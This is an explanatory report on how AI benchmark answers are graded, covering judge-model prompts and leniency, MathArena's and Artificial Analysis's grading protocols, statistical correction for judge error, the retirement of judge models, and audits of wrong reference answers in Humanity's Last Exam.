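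*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much less sensitivity to wording. Two GPT-OSS models judged solutions to research-level problems under three prompts: one used a 1–10 scale, one used the 0–7 scale, and one asked only whether the solution was correct. The judges scored each solution 64 times under each prompt, and the researchers averaged the scores. Rank correlations between the prompts were 0.91 to 0.96.

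The two results are compatible. A strict prompt can lower the marks of all the solutions, which turns many passes into fails but leaves their ranking almost unchanged. Averaging 64 scores also removes most of the random variation in a single verdict.

### Scores that cluster near 10

Son and colleagues compared prompts only for the GPT-OSS judges, which used most of the scale from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 judges gave mostly scores near 10, especially the larger model. A judge that gives 10 to both a correct and a wrong solution cannot rank them, however consistent it is. For both Qwen3 judges, more than half of the wrong solutions scored above the judge's average for the problem.

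A different grading scale might help, although nobody seems to have tested this on proofs. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers other kinds of tasks, models' grades agreed most with people's on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale.

### Testing whether a solution is useful

Son and colleagues propose scoring a solution by how much it helps with related problems, a method they call Consequence-Based Utility. A model receives the original problem and a candidate solution, then tries many times to solve a related problem whose answer is known. The candidate's score is the share of these attempts that are correct. The method requires no reference answer to the original problem.

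One example asks for a number associated with a symmetry group called D₈. The correct answer is 11,504, but a wrong solution counts a different kind of object and gets 170. The related problem asks for the corresponding number for another group, E₇. A model that follows the wrong solution will probably count the wrong objects again, while a correct solution shows it what to count.

The researchers tested the method on 70 original problems written by mathematicians and 122 variants of them. For each original problem, they collected one expert solution, four correct model solutions and five wrong ones. The same four models served as ordinary judges and as solvers of the related problems, with 64 attempts in each role. The table shows how often the top-ranked solution was correct, and how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random scores would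 give about 50% on the second measure.

| Model | Top solution correct: judge | Top solution correct: usefulness | Correct above wrong: judge | Correct above wrong: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |

The gain was largest for solutions written by experts. As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's correct solution above the average wrong one for 48.6% of the problems. With the usefulness score, the figure was 82.9%. Experts often write tersely, and Son and colleagues suggest that judges give too much credit for length and conventional formatting.

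The method works only if the related problems have the right difficulty. The model will solve problems that are too easy and fail ones that are too hard, whatever solution it has seen. On a set of easier contest problems, GPT-OSS-20B ranked correct solutions above wrong ones 69.1% of the time as an ordinary judge, compared with 64.0% when solutions were scored by usefulness. Good related problems are also expensive. The researchers paid about $600 for each set of a main problem, its variants and their solutions, though automatically generated variants showed promise.

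A solution with a sound method and an error in the last line might be just as useful as a correct one, so it could also score well. The experiment also used problems with short final answers, so it does not show how well the method works on pure proofs. The method is better suited to choosing among several attempts at a hard problem than to producing a benchmark score, because a usefulness of 60% does not translate into a mark out of 7.

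### How MathArena divides the work

Expert marking remains the standard for proofs, but it is slow and costly. Scientific American reported that the organizers of First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, paid experts to spend two days at Harvard reviewing the proofs. MathArena, a platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, uses human graders mainly where software is least reliable.

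For competitions with short answers, a program reads the final answer and compares it algebraically with the reference. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the platform asks a model to restate any answer that the program can't read. A judge model also checks every answer, and people review the cases where the judge and the program disagree, which make up fewer than 1% of the total. People also look for other signs of trouble, such as suspiciously short responses (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025).

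At first, two people independently marked every proof on the platform. The team later had official contest graders mark proofs for two university competitions, one of which did not tell its graders that a machine had written the proofs. For the 2026 USAMO, the team used three judge models and then reviewed their marks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the marking schemes from several sample solutions, following *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). People had to revise most of the schemes, because some excluded small variations on valid approaches. Gemini also rewrote the proofs in a uniform style, so that presentation would influence the judges less. The judges could run code to check calculations. If their marks were close, the lowest counted. Otherwise each judge read all three assessments and marked again, and the lowest new mark counted.

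The table shows the resulting scores for three models, along with the scores that each judge would have given alone.

| Model tested | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Three judges together | After human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% | 46.4% | 47.0% |

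A model can earn up to 168 marks across four attempts at each of six problems, and human review changed each total by a net of at most one mark. With Gemini as the only judge, GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 would have been 29 points instead of 48. Gemini graded Claude's proofs more generously than its own, so favouritism is a poor explanation for its leniency. A lenient judge raises weaker models' scores more because their proofs have more errors to overlook.

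The close match with the human marks probably overstates the judges' accuracy. The reviewers read the judges' explanations as they worked, and on the two geometry problems they assumed that the judges had found every error. The reviewers also found that small flaws in the wording of the marking schemes often misled the judges.

For research-level mathematics, MathArena does not rely on a judge to assess arguments. One test requires proofs in Lean, a formal language that a program can check. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 17% of those problems, compared with 74% of the platform's research questions with short answers. The two sets contain different problems, and a low score in Lean can also reflect difficulty with the language. Another test, BrokenArXiv, gives models statements to prove that are known to be false. The judge only decides whether the model claims to have a proof, and manual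 checks found that these decisions were almost always right.

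## Fixed protocols: how evaluators try to make scores comparable

Most exams have no equivalent of a program that checks formal proofs. To make scores comparable, evaluators use the same prompts, extraction rule and judge for every model, and some publish these settings so that readers can see when a setting changes. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes its settings in unusual detail.

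### The Artificial Analysis protocol

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, a weighted average that it uses to compare models. In September 2026, HLE counted for 10% of the index. In October, the company replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of HLE questions.

Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, at medium reasoning effort to judge HLE answers. The company names the judge on its methodology page but not on its HLE leaderboard. It chose this model after comparing the model's verdicts with human judgment on HLE and on AA-LCR, a test of long documents, but the methodology page gives no error rates. The company uses the official test and judge prompts, so its setup differs from Scale's in only a few known ways.

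| Setting | Scale | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,500, some with images | 2,158, text only |
| Test prompt | official | official |
| Judge prompt | official | official |
| Judge | o3-mini-2025-01-31 | GPT-5.6 Luna; GPT-4o until August 2026 |
| Temperature | 0 where possible | 0, or 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another |

For multiple-choice exams such as GPQA-Diamond, evaluators prompt the model to end its response with a line in the form "Answer: A". If the whole response is one letter, the program takes that letter as the answer. Otherwise it searches for "Answer:" followed by a letter, allowing for bold or italic type. If that fails, it tries eight more patterns in a fixed order, starting with a letter in a LaTeX box and ending with any letter followed by a space or symbol. When a pattern matches several times, the program uses the last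 match, because models sometimes correct themselves.

The looser patterns can extract the wrong letter. One matches "answer is" followed by any letter, so it extracts the "c" of "clearly" from "The answer is clearly B". The main pattern avoids this by requiring the letter to stand alone. The program needs the looser patterns only when a model doesn't follow the instruction. That seems to be uncommon, since rules nearly always found an answer in Molfese and colleagues' test when the prompt fixed the format.

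Some of the company's other tests combine rules with a judge. In AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis, a program accepts any answer that equals the reference number at the requested precision, even if the judge rejected it. The program never rejects an answer, so it can't correct the judge for accepting a wrong one.

For the AIME, which the company no longer reports, a program compared answers algebraically and Llama 3.3 70B was the backup judge. The judge's prompt, written by OpenAI, allows only trivial simplifications. One of its examples gives "No" as the correct verdict for 3245/5 and 649, with a note that the two are equal. The algebra program would normally have accepted the pair as equal first, but a judge working alone with this prompt would reject it.

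For open-ended work, the company uses panels of three judges from different developers to limit favouritism. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, it assigns each pass-or-fail criterion to one of the three, which grades that criterion for every model. A lenient judge may still make a criterion too easy, but it does so for all models. HLE has a single judge, and the methodology page reports no test of whether that judge favours OpenAI's models.

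The number of repeats depends on the benchmark. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions once and the 40 physics problems in its CritPt test five times, then averages the scores. Repeats reduce the effect of random variation in a model's answers, but they do not add questions, so with 40 problems and a score of 70%, the sampling error can still be as large as ±14 points.

### What changed between versions

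The company numbers each version of the index and keeps a list of changes. The table shows the main changes to grading in 2026 and whether the list or the benchmark's description mentions regrading old responses.

| Index version | Benchmark | Change to grading | Older scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January to June | AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | New judge after the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash | not stated |
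| 4.1.1, August | HLE | GPT-4o replaced by GPT-5.6 Luna | not stated |
| 4.1.1, August | AA-LCR | Qwen3-235B replaced by GPT-5.6 Luna | not stated |
| 4.1.1, August | AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3 Flash replaced by GPT-5.6 Luna | not stated |
| 4.2, September | AA-LCR | Clearer grading instructions, 16 corrected answers | not comparable |
| 4.2, September | SciCode (scientific programming) | Time limit for running code raised from 60 to 300 seconds | re-graded |
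| 5.0.1, November | CritPt v2 | More robust grading program | all models re-graded |

The list contains no change to the multiple-choice patterns.

On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced "grading infrastructure upgrades" with version 4.2. On SciCode, some correct programs had failed because they ran too slowly for the old time limit. The responses had not changed, so the company could run the same programs again with more time and replace the old scores.

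The upgrade to AA-LCR is harder to interpret. The test has 100 questions, so the 16 corrected answers could move a score by up to 16 points. The judge had also changed only a month earlier, so a difference between a model's scores on the old and new versions could come from the answers, the instructions or the judge. The company warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

For HLE, readers cannot tell whether a score from before August 2026 is still based on GPT-4o's grading. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 53%, probably with GPT-4o as the judge, to 55.5%, and a change of judge may explain the rise. If the judge were the only cause, GPT-5.6 Luna would have to accept, on balance, about 5% of the answers that GPT-4o had rejected. That is possible, but the company may also have retested the model.

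The three benchmarks whose judge changed in August made up 30% of the next version of the index. If the new judge had raised all three scores by 2 points, the index would have risen by 0.6 points.

Changes to the mix of benchmarks have larger effects. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader, up from 3 in version 4.3. New models may have contributed to the wider gap, but version 5 also replaced much of the test material. The company launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time on one continuous scale.

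### A pinned judge and shared ranks

Scale has kept the same version of o3-mini as its HLE judge, a practice evaluators call pinning. This keeps old and new scores comparable but also preserves the judge's mistakes. Artificial Analysis instead switched to a newer judge, accepting that its old and new scores would not be directly comparable.

Scale Labs, which runs the official leaderboard for Phan and colleagues' benchmark, also ranks models in a way that discourages readers from making too much of small gaps. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose 95% confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. In late 2026, five models scored between 44.32% and 46.50%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points, and all five ranked second behind a model at 54.80%.

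The rule is stricter than an ordinary significance test. Two scores near 45% must differ by about 3.9 points before their intervals separate, whereas an ordinary test on two independent scores would require a difference of only about 2.8. The extra margin happens to give some protection against grading errors, but if the judge inflated one model's score by 2 points relative to the other's, a real gap of 2.5 points could still appear significant.

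### Shared software still leaves differences

Evaluators can also use shared software, such as Inspect from UK AISI or Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which comes with prompts, settings and graders for many benchmarks. If two evaluators run the same version of the software with the same settings, their scores should differ only because of chance and how they access the model.

However, there are several such libraries, and their defaults differ. Epoch AI compared four implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found a default temperature of 0 in EleutherAI's library for models accessed online, 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench, and 1 in OpenAI's code for gpt-oss. The prompts in simple-evals and openbench are almost identical, but only the simple-evals prompt includes an instruction to think step by step. Simple-evals also sends different standing instructions to different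 models, including a long one for two Claude models.

These differences seem to matter little on GPQA-Diamond, where developers' scores agree with independent runs. Epoch AI found that the choice of company hosting the model had a larger effect. Some hosts of open-weight models returned empty responses or cut responses off below the advertised length, and a grader marks these wrong even though the model is not at fault. One host ignored the requested reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. These problems affected newer models, which evaluators most want to test quickly, more than established ones.

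The way evaluators connect to a model can also affect its score. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a customer service test, between its own interface and the standard one. When models work as agents, the software that gives them tools also affects scores. Changing this software moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

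Artificial Analysis tries to limit such effects by repeating failed requests up to 30 times and having people review any question that still fails. It does not publish results affected by persistent failures. For tests on long PDF files, it also does the text extraction itself, because each company's built-in document reader works differently.

### What standards bodies ask for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of a voluntary guide to good practice in automated benchmarking, and took comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results.

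*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide tells evaluators to validate automatic scoring against human judgments on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias. It also tells them to record any change they make to the prompt or marking criteria during testing, along with the reason for it and its effect on the results.

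A useful record would give another evaluator the test prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and host needed to reproduce the responses, and the extraction rule, judge version, judge prompt and treatment of missing answers needed to reproduce the marks. Alibaba's note "HLE: judged by GPT-4o" gives only part of one item, the judge version. Artificial Analysis publishes nearly all of these details and warns readers when its setup differs from the original. For GDP.pdf, a test made by Surge AI, it explains that its scores are not comparable with Surge's because both the document input and the judge differ.

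### One prompt for all models, or the best prompt for each?

Giving every model the same prompt simplifies comparison, because one model's lead can't come from extra work on its prompt. Epoch AI warns that customizing the setup for each model risks optimizing for the test.

Trying several prompts and keeping the best result also inflates a score, even if the prompts are equally good. Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the model's average. If an evaluator tries ten prompts on one model and only one on another, the first model gains about 3 points by chance.

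One argument for tailoring prompts is that the same instruction can affect models very differently. In Sang and colleagues' test, one Qwen3 model lost twice as many points on MATH-500 as another when asked for an "Answer:" line instead of a box. A model that had learned to write "Answer:" would have had an advantage unrelated to mathematics. Artificial Analysis asks for a similar line on multiple-choice exams. Its answer-extraction patterns would find most boxed letters, but they could not undo any harm the instruction did to the model's reasoning.

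The international network resolves part of the dispute by treating prompting and grading separately. Grading should always be the same for every model. The prompt may vary if the evaluator wants to know what each model can do at its best, but should stay fixed if the evaluator wants to compare how models respond to the same instructions. For a safety test, where underestimating a dangerous ability could cause harm, using the best prompt for each model is usually more informative. A buyer who plans to use one set of instructions with several models would learn more from a single prompt.

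An evaluator who tailors prompts to each model can still make the comparison fair by trying the same number of prompts for every model, choosing the best on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Using separate questions removes the gain from a prompt that happened to suit the first set. This method takes more model runs, and small exams such as GPQA-Diamond have few questions to split between the two sets.

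Most protocols mix the two approaches. Artificial Analysis describes its conditions as identical, but it uses each developer's recommended temperature and lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If evaluators know how often their judge errs, they can correct the score afterwards. As before, s is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Rearranging the formula for reported accuracy gives

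true accuracy = (reported accuracy − f) / (s − f).

To estimate s and f, people mark a sample of responses by hand and compare their marks with the judge's. Suppose the judge accepts 97% of correct answers (s) and 2% of wrong ones (f), and scores a model at 49.5%. The corrected score is (0.495 − 0.02) / (0.97 − 0.02) = 0.475 / 0.95 = 50%.

The sample only estimates s and f, so the corrected score has a wider margin of error than the reported one. Lee and colleagues construct confidence intervals that include both sources of uncertainty. Let r be the reported accuracy, p the corrected accuracy and n the number of questions. If people marked *a* correct answers and *b* wrong ones, the 95% margin is approximately

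1.96 / (s − f) × √[ r(1 − r)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/*a* + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/*b* ].

The first term under the root comes from the exam's limited number of questions, and the other two come from the hand-marked sample. The table applies the formula to the same example.

| Hand-marked responses | Margin with 2,500 questions | Margin with unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 correct, 50 wrong | ±3.8 points | ±3.2 |
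| 100 correct, 100 wrong | ±3.1 | ±2.3 |
| 500 correct, 500 wrong | ±2.3 | ±1.0 |

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that more test questions cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the hand-marked sample. The uncorrected score had a margin of ±2.0 points and a bias of only half a point, so correcting it with 200 hand-marked responses adds more uncertainty than it removes bias. Combining the judge's scores with the human marks is still much better than using the 200 human marks alone, which would give a margin of ±6.9 points.

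The correction is more valuable on a very hard exam, but the choice of responses to mark matters more. The same judge gives a score of 6.75% to a model with a true accuracy of 5%. If the evaluator marks 100 correct and 100 wrong answers by hand, the corrected score is 5% ± 2.9 points. On average the judge will accept two of the wrong answers, but there is a 13% chance that it accepts none. The evaluator would then estimate f as zero, and the correction would raise the score to about 7% instead of lowering it. Marking 1,000 wrong answers instead of 100 would reduce the margin to ±1.4 points.

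The formula also requires a judge that can tell correct answers from wrong ones. If a judge accepts every answer, s and f are both 1 and the formula divides by zero, even though the judge is 90% accurate when the model is right 90% of the time. With a less extreme judge, dividing by s − f still magnifies every error in the estimate. When s − f is 0.5, the margin is at least twice as wide as the uncertainty in the judge's marks alone.

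### When the error rates differ between models

A correction based on one model's responses works for another only if the judge errs at the same rate on both. The two equally good models from the first section scored 47.0% and 49.5% because the judge accepted 94% of one model's correct answers and 99% of the other's. If an evaluator pools their responses and uses the average rate of 96.5% for both, the corrected scores are 48.7% and 51.3%. Their average is now right, but the false lead has grown from 2.5 points to 2.6. If the evaluator uses each model's own rate instead, both corrected scores are 50%.

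Evaluators can therefore either assume that s and f are stable across models or mark new responses for every model. Fiedler compares these approaches. The formula above belongs to the first, since it needs only one labelled set for the judge. An alternative called PPI++ uses human marks on the tested model's own responses:

corrected score = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all responses − judge's average on the sample).

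The weight λ determines how much the judge contributes. If the judge is good, λ is close to 1 and the thousands of automatic marks make the estimate more precise. λ is close to 0 when the judge is nearly useless, which leaves roughly the human average. With a bad judge, the margin of error is therefore no wider than the human sample alone would give, whereas the other formula magnifies the noise.

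However, marking 200 responses per model by hand means 10,000 human marks for a leaderboard of 50 models, and on HLE some of them require an expert. As a compromise, evaluators could mark a smaller sample from each model and look for clear differences in the judge's error rates before pooling. But with only 100 correct answers per model, an estimate of s near 97% has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so this check would miss many differences large enough to change a close ranking.

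Neither Scale nor Artificial Analysis describes correcting its HLE scores for judge error.

### The judges that are disappearing

Pinning a judge works only while its developer keeps it running. OpenAI has announced shutdown dates for both judges that HLE's makers have used.

| Judge | Used for HLE by | Notice | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-2025-01-31 | Scale | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
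| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | HLE's makers at first; Artificial Analysis until August 2026 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Artificial Analysis | none by November 2026 | none by November 2026 |

The retirement date for o3-mini comes from the August version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*. In November, Scale's leaderboard still listed o3-mini as the judge and labeled the score for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as new. Scale may have graded that model before the retirement date, or it may have an arrangement with OpenAI, which sometimes sells dedicated access to retired models. It could also have changed judges without updating the page.

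OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o. Alibaba's HLE test will soon be difficult to repeat, whichever version of GPT-4o it used. The first dated version was due to shut down in October, and the last two shut down on the same day in January.

The date can also depend on the host. According to Microsoft Learn, standard deployments of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud service ended on March 31, 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's date. The same problem affects HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Artificial Analysis grades it with GPT-4.1 to match OpenAI's original setup, and that model also shuts down in January.

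Evaluators can avoid losing a judge model when its provider retires it by choosing an open-weight judge and keeping a copy. One open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, was more accurate than GPT-4o on the standard set of Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench. Evaluators would also have to keep the software that runs the model because, according to Epoch AI, even how a model is divided among processors slightly affects its results.

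### Linking old scores to new ones

When evaluators have to replace a judge, they can have the new judge grade the old responses. Suppose the old judge accepted 400 of a model's 1,000 responses. The new judge accepts 392 of those 400 and 18 of the 600 that the old judge rejected. The model's score rises from 40.0% to 41.0% only because the judge changed.

If the evaluator kept the old marks, it can make this comparison without the old judge. It should still run both judges side by side before the shutdown if it can, because nobody can measure the old judge's random variation afterwards. OpenAI also advises customers to run the old and new models side by side when they replace any model.

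If some models' responses are lost, the evaluator can estimate their new scores from their old scores and the other models' results. In the example, the new judge accepted 98% of the answers that the old judge had accepted and 3% of those it had rejected. At these rates, a model with an old score of 20% would move to 0.98 × 20 + 0.03 × 80 = 22.0%, and one with 80% would move to 79.0%, so adding one point to every old score would be wrong. The estimate is rough because the two rates may differ between models, so the evaluator should calculate them from several models that differ in strength and developer.

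Fiedler notes that an evaluator can also reuse a hand-marked sample to estimate a new judge's error rates, by running the judge on the responses people have already labelled.

Re-grading old responses cannot make them comparable with new ones when the test prompt has changed, because the old responses answer different instructions. The evaluator then has to run the old models again, but developers retire those too. OpenAI scheduled o1, one of the first models tested on HLE, to shut down on the same day as o3-mini.

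## Rechecked answer keys: what a perfect judge would still get wrong

The previous section's methods for correcting a judge's errors all assume that the reference answers are right, but some HLE questions have wrong ones. On those questions, a judge that compared responses with the reference answers without error would still reject correct responses and accept ones that repeat the mistake.

Let w be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer and p the model's accuracy on the other questions. Let m be the share of the wrong-reference questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the reference. With a perfect judge,

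reported accuracy = (1 − w)·p + w·m.

If w is 15%, p is 50% and m is 4%, the model scores 42.5 + 0.6 = 43.1%. A model that answered every question correctly would score 85%. A score well above 85% would be suspicious, because the easiest way to match wrong reference answers is to memorize or look up HLE's published answers.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. A model that scores 8% misses 92% of the questions, and wrong reference answers explain only a small part of those misses. Claude Mythos 5 scored 64.5% with tools, so it missed 35.5%, and a 15% error rate in the answer key could account for about two-fifths of those misses.

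### How often experts disagree with the reference answers

Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public reference answers, or about 385 questions. They ran two rounds of audits, each on a sample of a few hundred questions, and question writers could reply to auditors' objections. If the estimate comes from one round, its sampling error is 4 or 5 percentage points in either direction.

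The 15.4% is only a rough guide to how many reference answers are wrong, because it measures disagreement, which can differ from error. An auditor can be wrong about a hard question, and an author can defend a bad answer persuasively, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

On a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions reviewed by several experts, the disagreement rate was about 18%. The rate depends on how many experts have to object, and it rose to 25% when one was enough. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound questions, independently of one another, at least one will object to 14% of the sound questions, but a majority will object to only 0.7%.

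### FutureHouse's audit

The disagreement over biology and chemistry began in July 2025, when FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published its own audit. FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions in these subjects. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit combined human review with AI-backed analysis. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

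FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the exam. Contributors competed for a prize pool of $500,000, and a question could win only if the models were marked wrong on it. Nearly all questions with a wrong reference answer meet that condition, because models rarely make exactly the same mistake as the author.

A small error rate among submissions can therefore become a large one among the questions that pass. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500, or 27%, of the 13,000 questions that went to human reviewers. The reviewers had only a few minutes for each question and, according to The Decoder, did not have to check its accuracy fully.

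In their reply, Phan and colleagues point out that their 25% figure, which counts any single objection, is close to FutureHouse's result, but they prefer the 18% figure because experts sometimes overruled each other. They also argue that some questions draw on their writers' laboratory experience, which a literature search cannot confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

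These are good reasons not to count an answer as wrong merely because nobody has published it. They are less convincing when published research contradicts the answer, which is what FutureHouse reported. By even the lower estimate, nearly one in five of these questions is in dispute, so both sides agree the problem is substantial.

### How HLE-Verified rechecked the exam

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba published *HLE-Verified*, a recheck of all 2,500 questions. They examined each question, its reference answer and the author's worked solution separately.

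In the first stage, outside experts judged whether each of the three was valid. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and a judge model compared their answers with the reference. Experts on the team then weighed this evidence and confirmed a question only if they considered both its wording and its answer sound. They confirmed 668 questions according to the third version of the *HLE-Verified* paper, and 641 according to another version.

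In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable. AI models suggested further repairs, and the internal experts chose one version or combined several, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain because they depend on unstated assumptions, experts could not agree, or the team lacked the necessary knowledge. The repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so an uncertain question in the humanities may be sound.

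Some of the reference answers were clearly wrong. One was a geometry formula whose results disagreed with a direct count for small cases. In a medical question, the author had placed the damage that causes an eye-movement disorder in the wrong part of the brain.

A question about speculative decoding is more debatable. In this technique, a small "draft" model proposes the next piece of text, and a larger "target" model accepts it with probability

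min(1, target probability / draft probability).

The question is what acceptance rate to expect when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate should be exactly 1. The original reference answer was "less than 1", because different calculation routines on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, reasoning that the question is about the algorithm. But the question's author was probably thinking of real hardware, where the rate can fall slightly below 1, so the revision may have replaced a trick question with an easier textbook one.

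### What happened to the scores

Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text questions before and after the revision, averaging five runs. They report gains of 7 to 10 points overall, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer they had revised. The table covers the seven models with published scores. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after | All other questions |
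|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | about 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | about 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | about 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | about 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | about 24% |

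A few of the figures are unreliable. DeepSeek gains 11.5 points in the published table but 10.8 in the text, and both exceed the stated range. Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking have identical scores on the original questions in both columns, which may be a copying error.

For most of the models, the overall gain is 26% of the gain on the revised questions. These questions must therefore make up about 26% of the exam's text questions, or roughly 560 of 2,158. That is far fewer than 1,143, even if all 342 questions with images were also revised. The team must have changed only the worked solution in at least 240 of the revised questions. HLE's judge never receives the worked solution, so changing it cannot affect a score.

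The 26% is still well above Phan and colleagues' 15.4%, but the two teams counted different things. Many of the revisions fixed notation rather than a wrong answer. In computer science, for example, 94.6% of the faults in the wording were errors of formatting or notation. Phan and colleagues also let contributors respond to objections, which Zhai and colleagues do not mention doing.

Wrong reference answers also distort calibration error. A model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the reference is wrong. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%.

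### Did the order of the models change?

Across the whole exam, the models' order stayed the same, apart from the tie between Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but some gaps changed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points on the original questions to 4.9 on the revised exam, while DeepSeek's lead over Grok grew from 5.0 to 7.4.

On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, and Gemini dropped from second to third. The new order could easily be due to chance, because six of the seven models scored within about 5 points of one another, and a score near 50% on about 560 questions has a sampling error of about ±4 points.

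The recheck therefore supports the original ranking of these models much better than it supports their original scores. Models with closer scores might well have changed rank, since the gains differed by up to 4 points.

### Did the repairs make the exam easier?

The revised questions went from being the hardest for every model to the easiest. The change was most striking for weaker models such as Grok, which answered 43% of these questions correctly after the revision, compared with about 24% of the others. The seven models' scores spanned 24 points on the other questions but only 9 on the revised ones.

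One possible cause is that AI models helped with the recheck. The prompt for proposing repairs included earlier model responses, so a new reference answer could come from the models. If several models make the same mistake and the experts adopt it, a correct reference becomes wrong and the models' scores rise. Zhai and colleagues write that experts made the final decisions and that agreement among models did not count as proof. They do not name the models that helped, so it is unclear whether they also tested any of them.

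There are also innocent explanations. A wrong reference is easiest to spot when several models agree on a different answer. This happens mostly on questions that models can solve, so the repaired questions would be easier even if every new answer were correct. The other questions also include many of the uncertain ones, whose references may still be wrong, and this lowers the scores in the last column.

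A comparison with the 668 confirmed questions would be more informative because it would leave out the uncertain ones. If the models did equally well on the confirmed and revised questions, there would be little reason to suspect that the repairs had made the exam easier. A more direct test would have experts solve a random sample of the revised questions without seeing any model's answer or either reference answer.

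Alibaba also has a commercial interest in the results, since it develops the Qwen models. The scores show no sign of favoritism. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points in the table and 8.9 in the text, close to the average gain of 9, and still finished fifth of seven. The team also published the revised questions, so others can check its changes.

### Why judges differ most on wrong references

A wrong reference can also widen the gap between two judges. Suppose the person who wrote the pendulum question forgot to correct for the wide swing and gave 2.01 seconds as the reference, when the correct answer is 2.04. The two numbers differ by 1.5%, so a judge with a 2% tolerance accepts the correct answer and one with a 1% tolerance rejects it. Both judges accept 2.01 from a model that makes the same mistake as the question writer.

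If the reference and the correct answer are far apart, such as 170 and 11,504, strict and lenient judges both reject the correct answer. They are most likely to disagree when the reference is nearly right but is badly rounded, leaves out one item of a list, or lacks a necessary condition. A strict judge then rejects the correct answer as inconsistent with the reference, while a lenient one accepts it because it treats the difference as a detail.

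Suppose 375 of HLE's 2,500 reference answers (15%) are wrong, and a model answers 180 of those 375 questions correctly. A strict judge rejects all 180 answers, and a lenient one accepts 36. On the other 2,125 questions, the judges disagree about 20 responses, but each accepts 10 of them, so these disagreements cancel out. The lenient judge scores the model 1.4 points higher, entirely because of the questions with wrong references.

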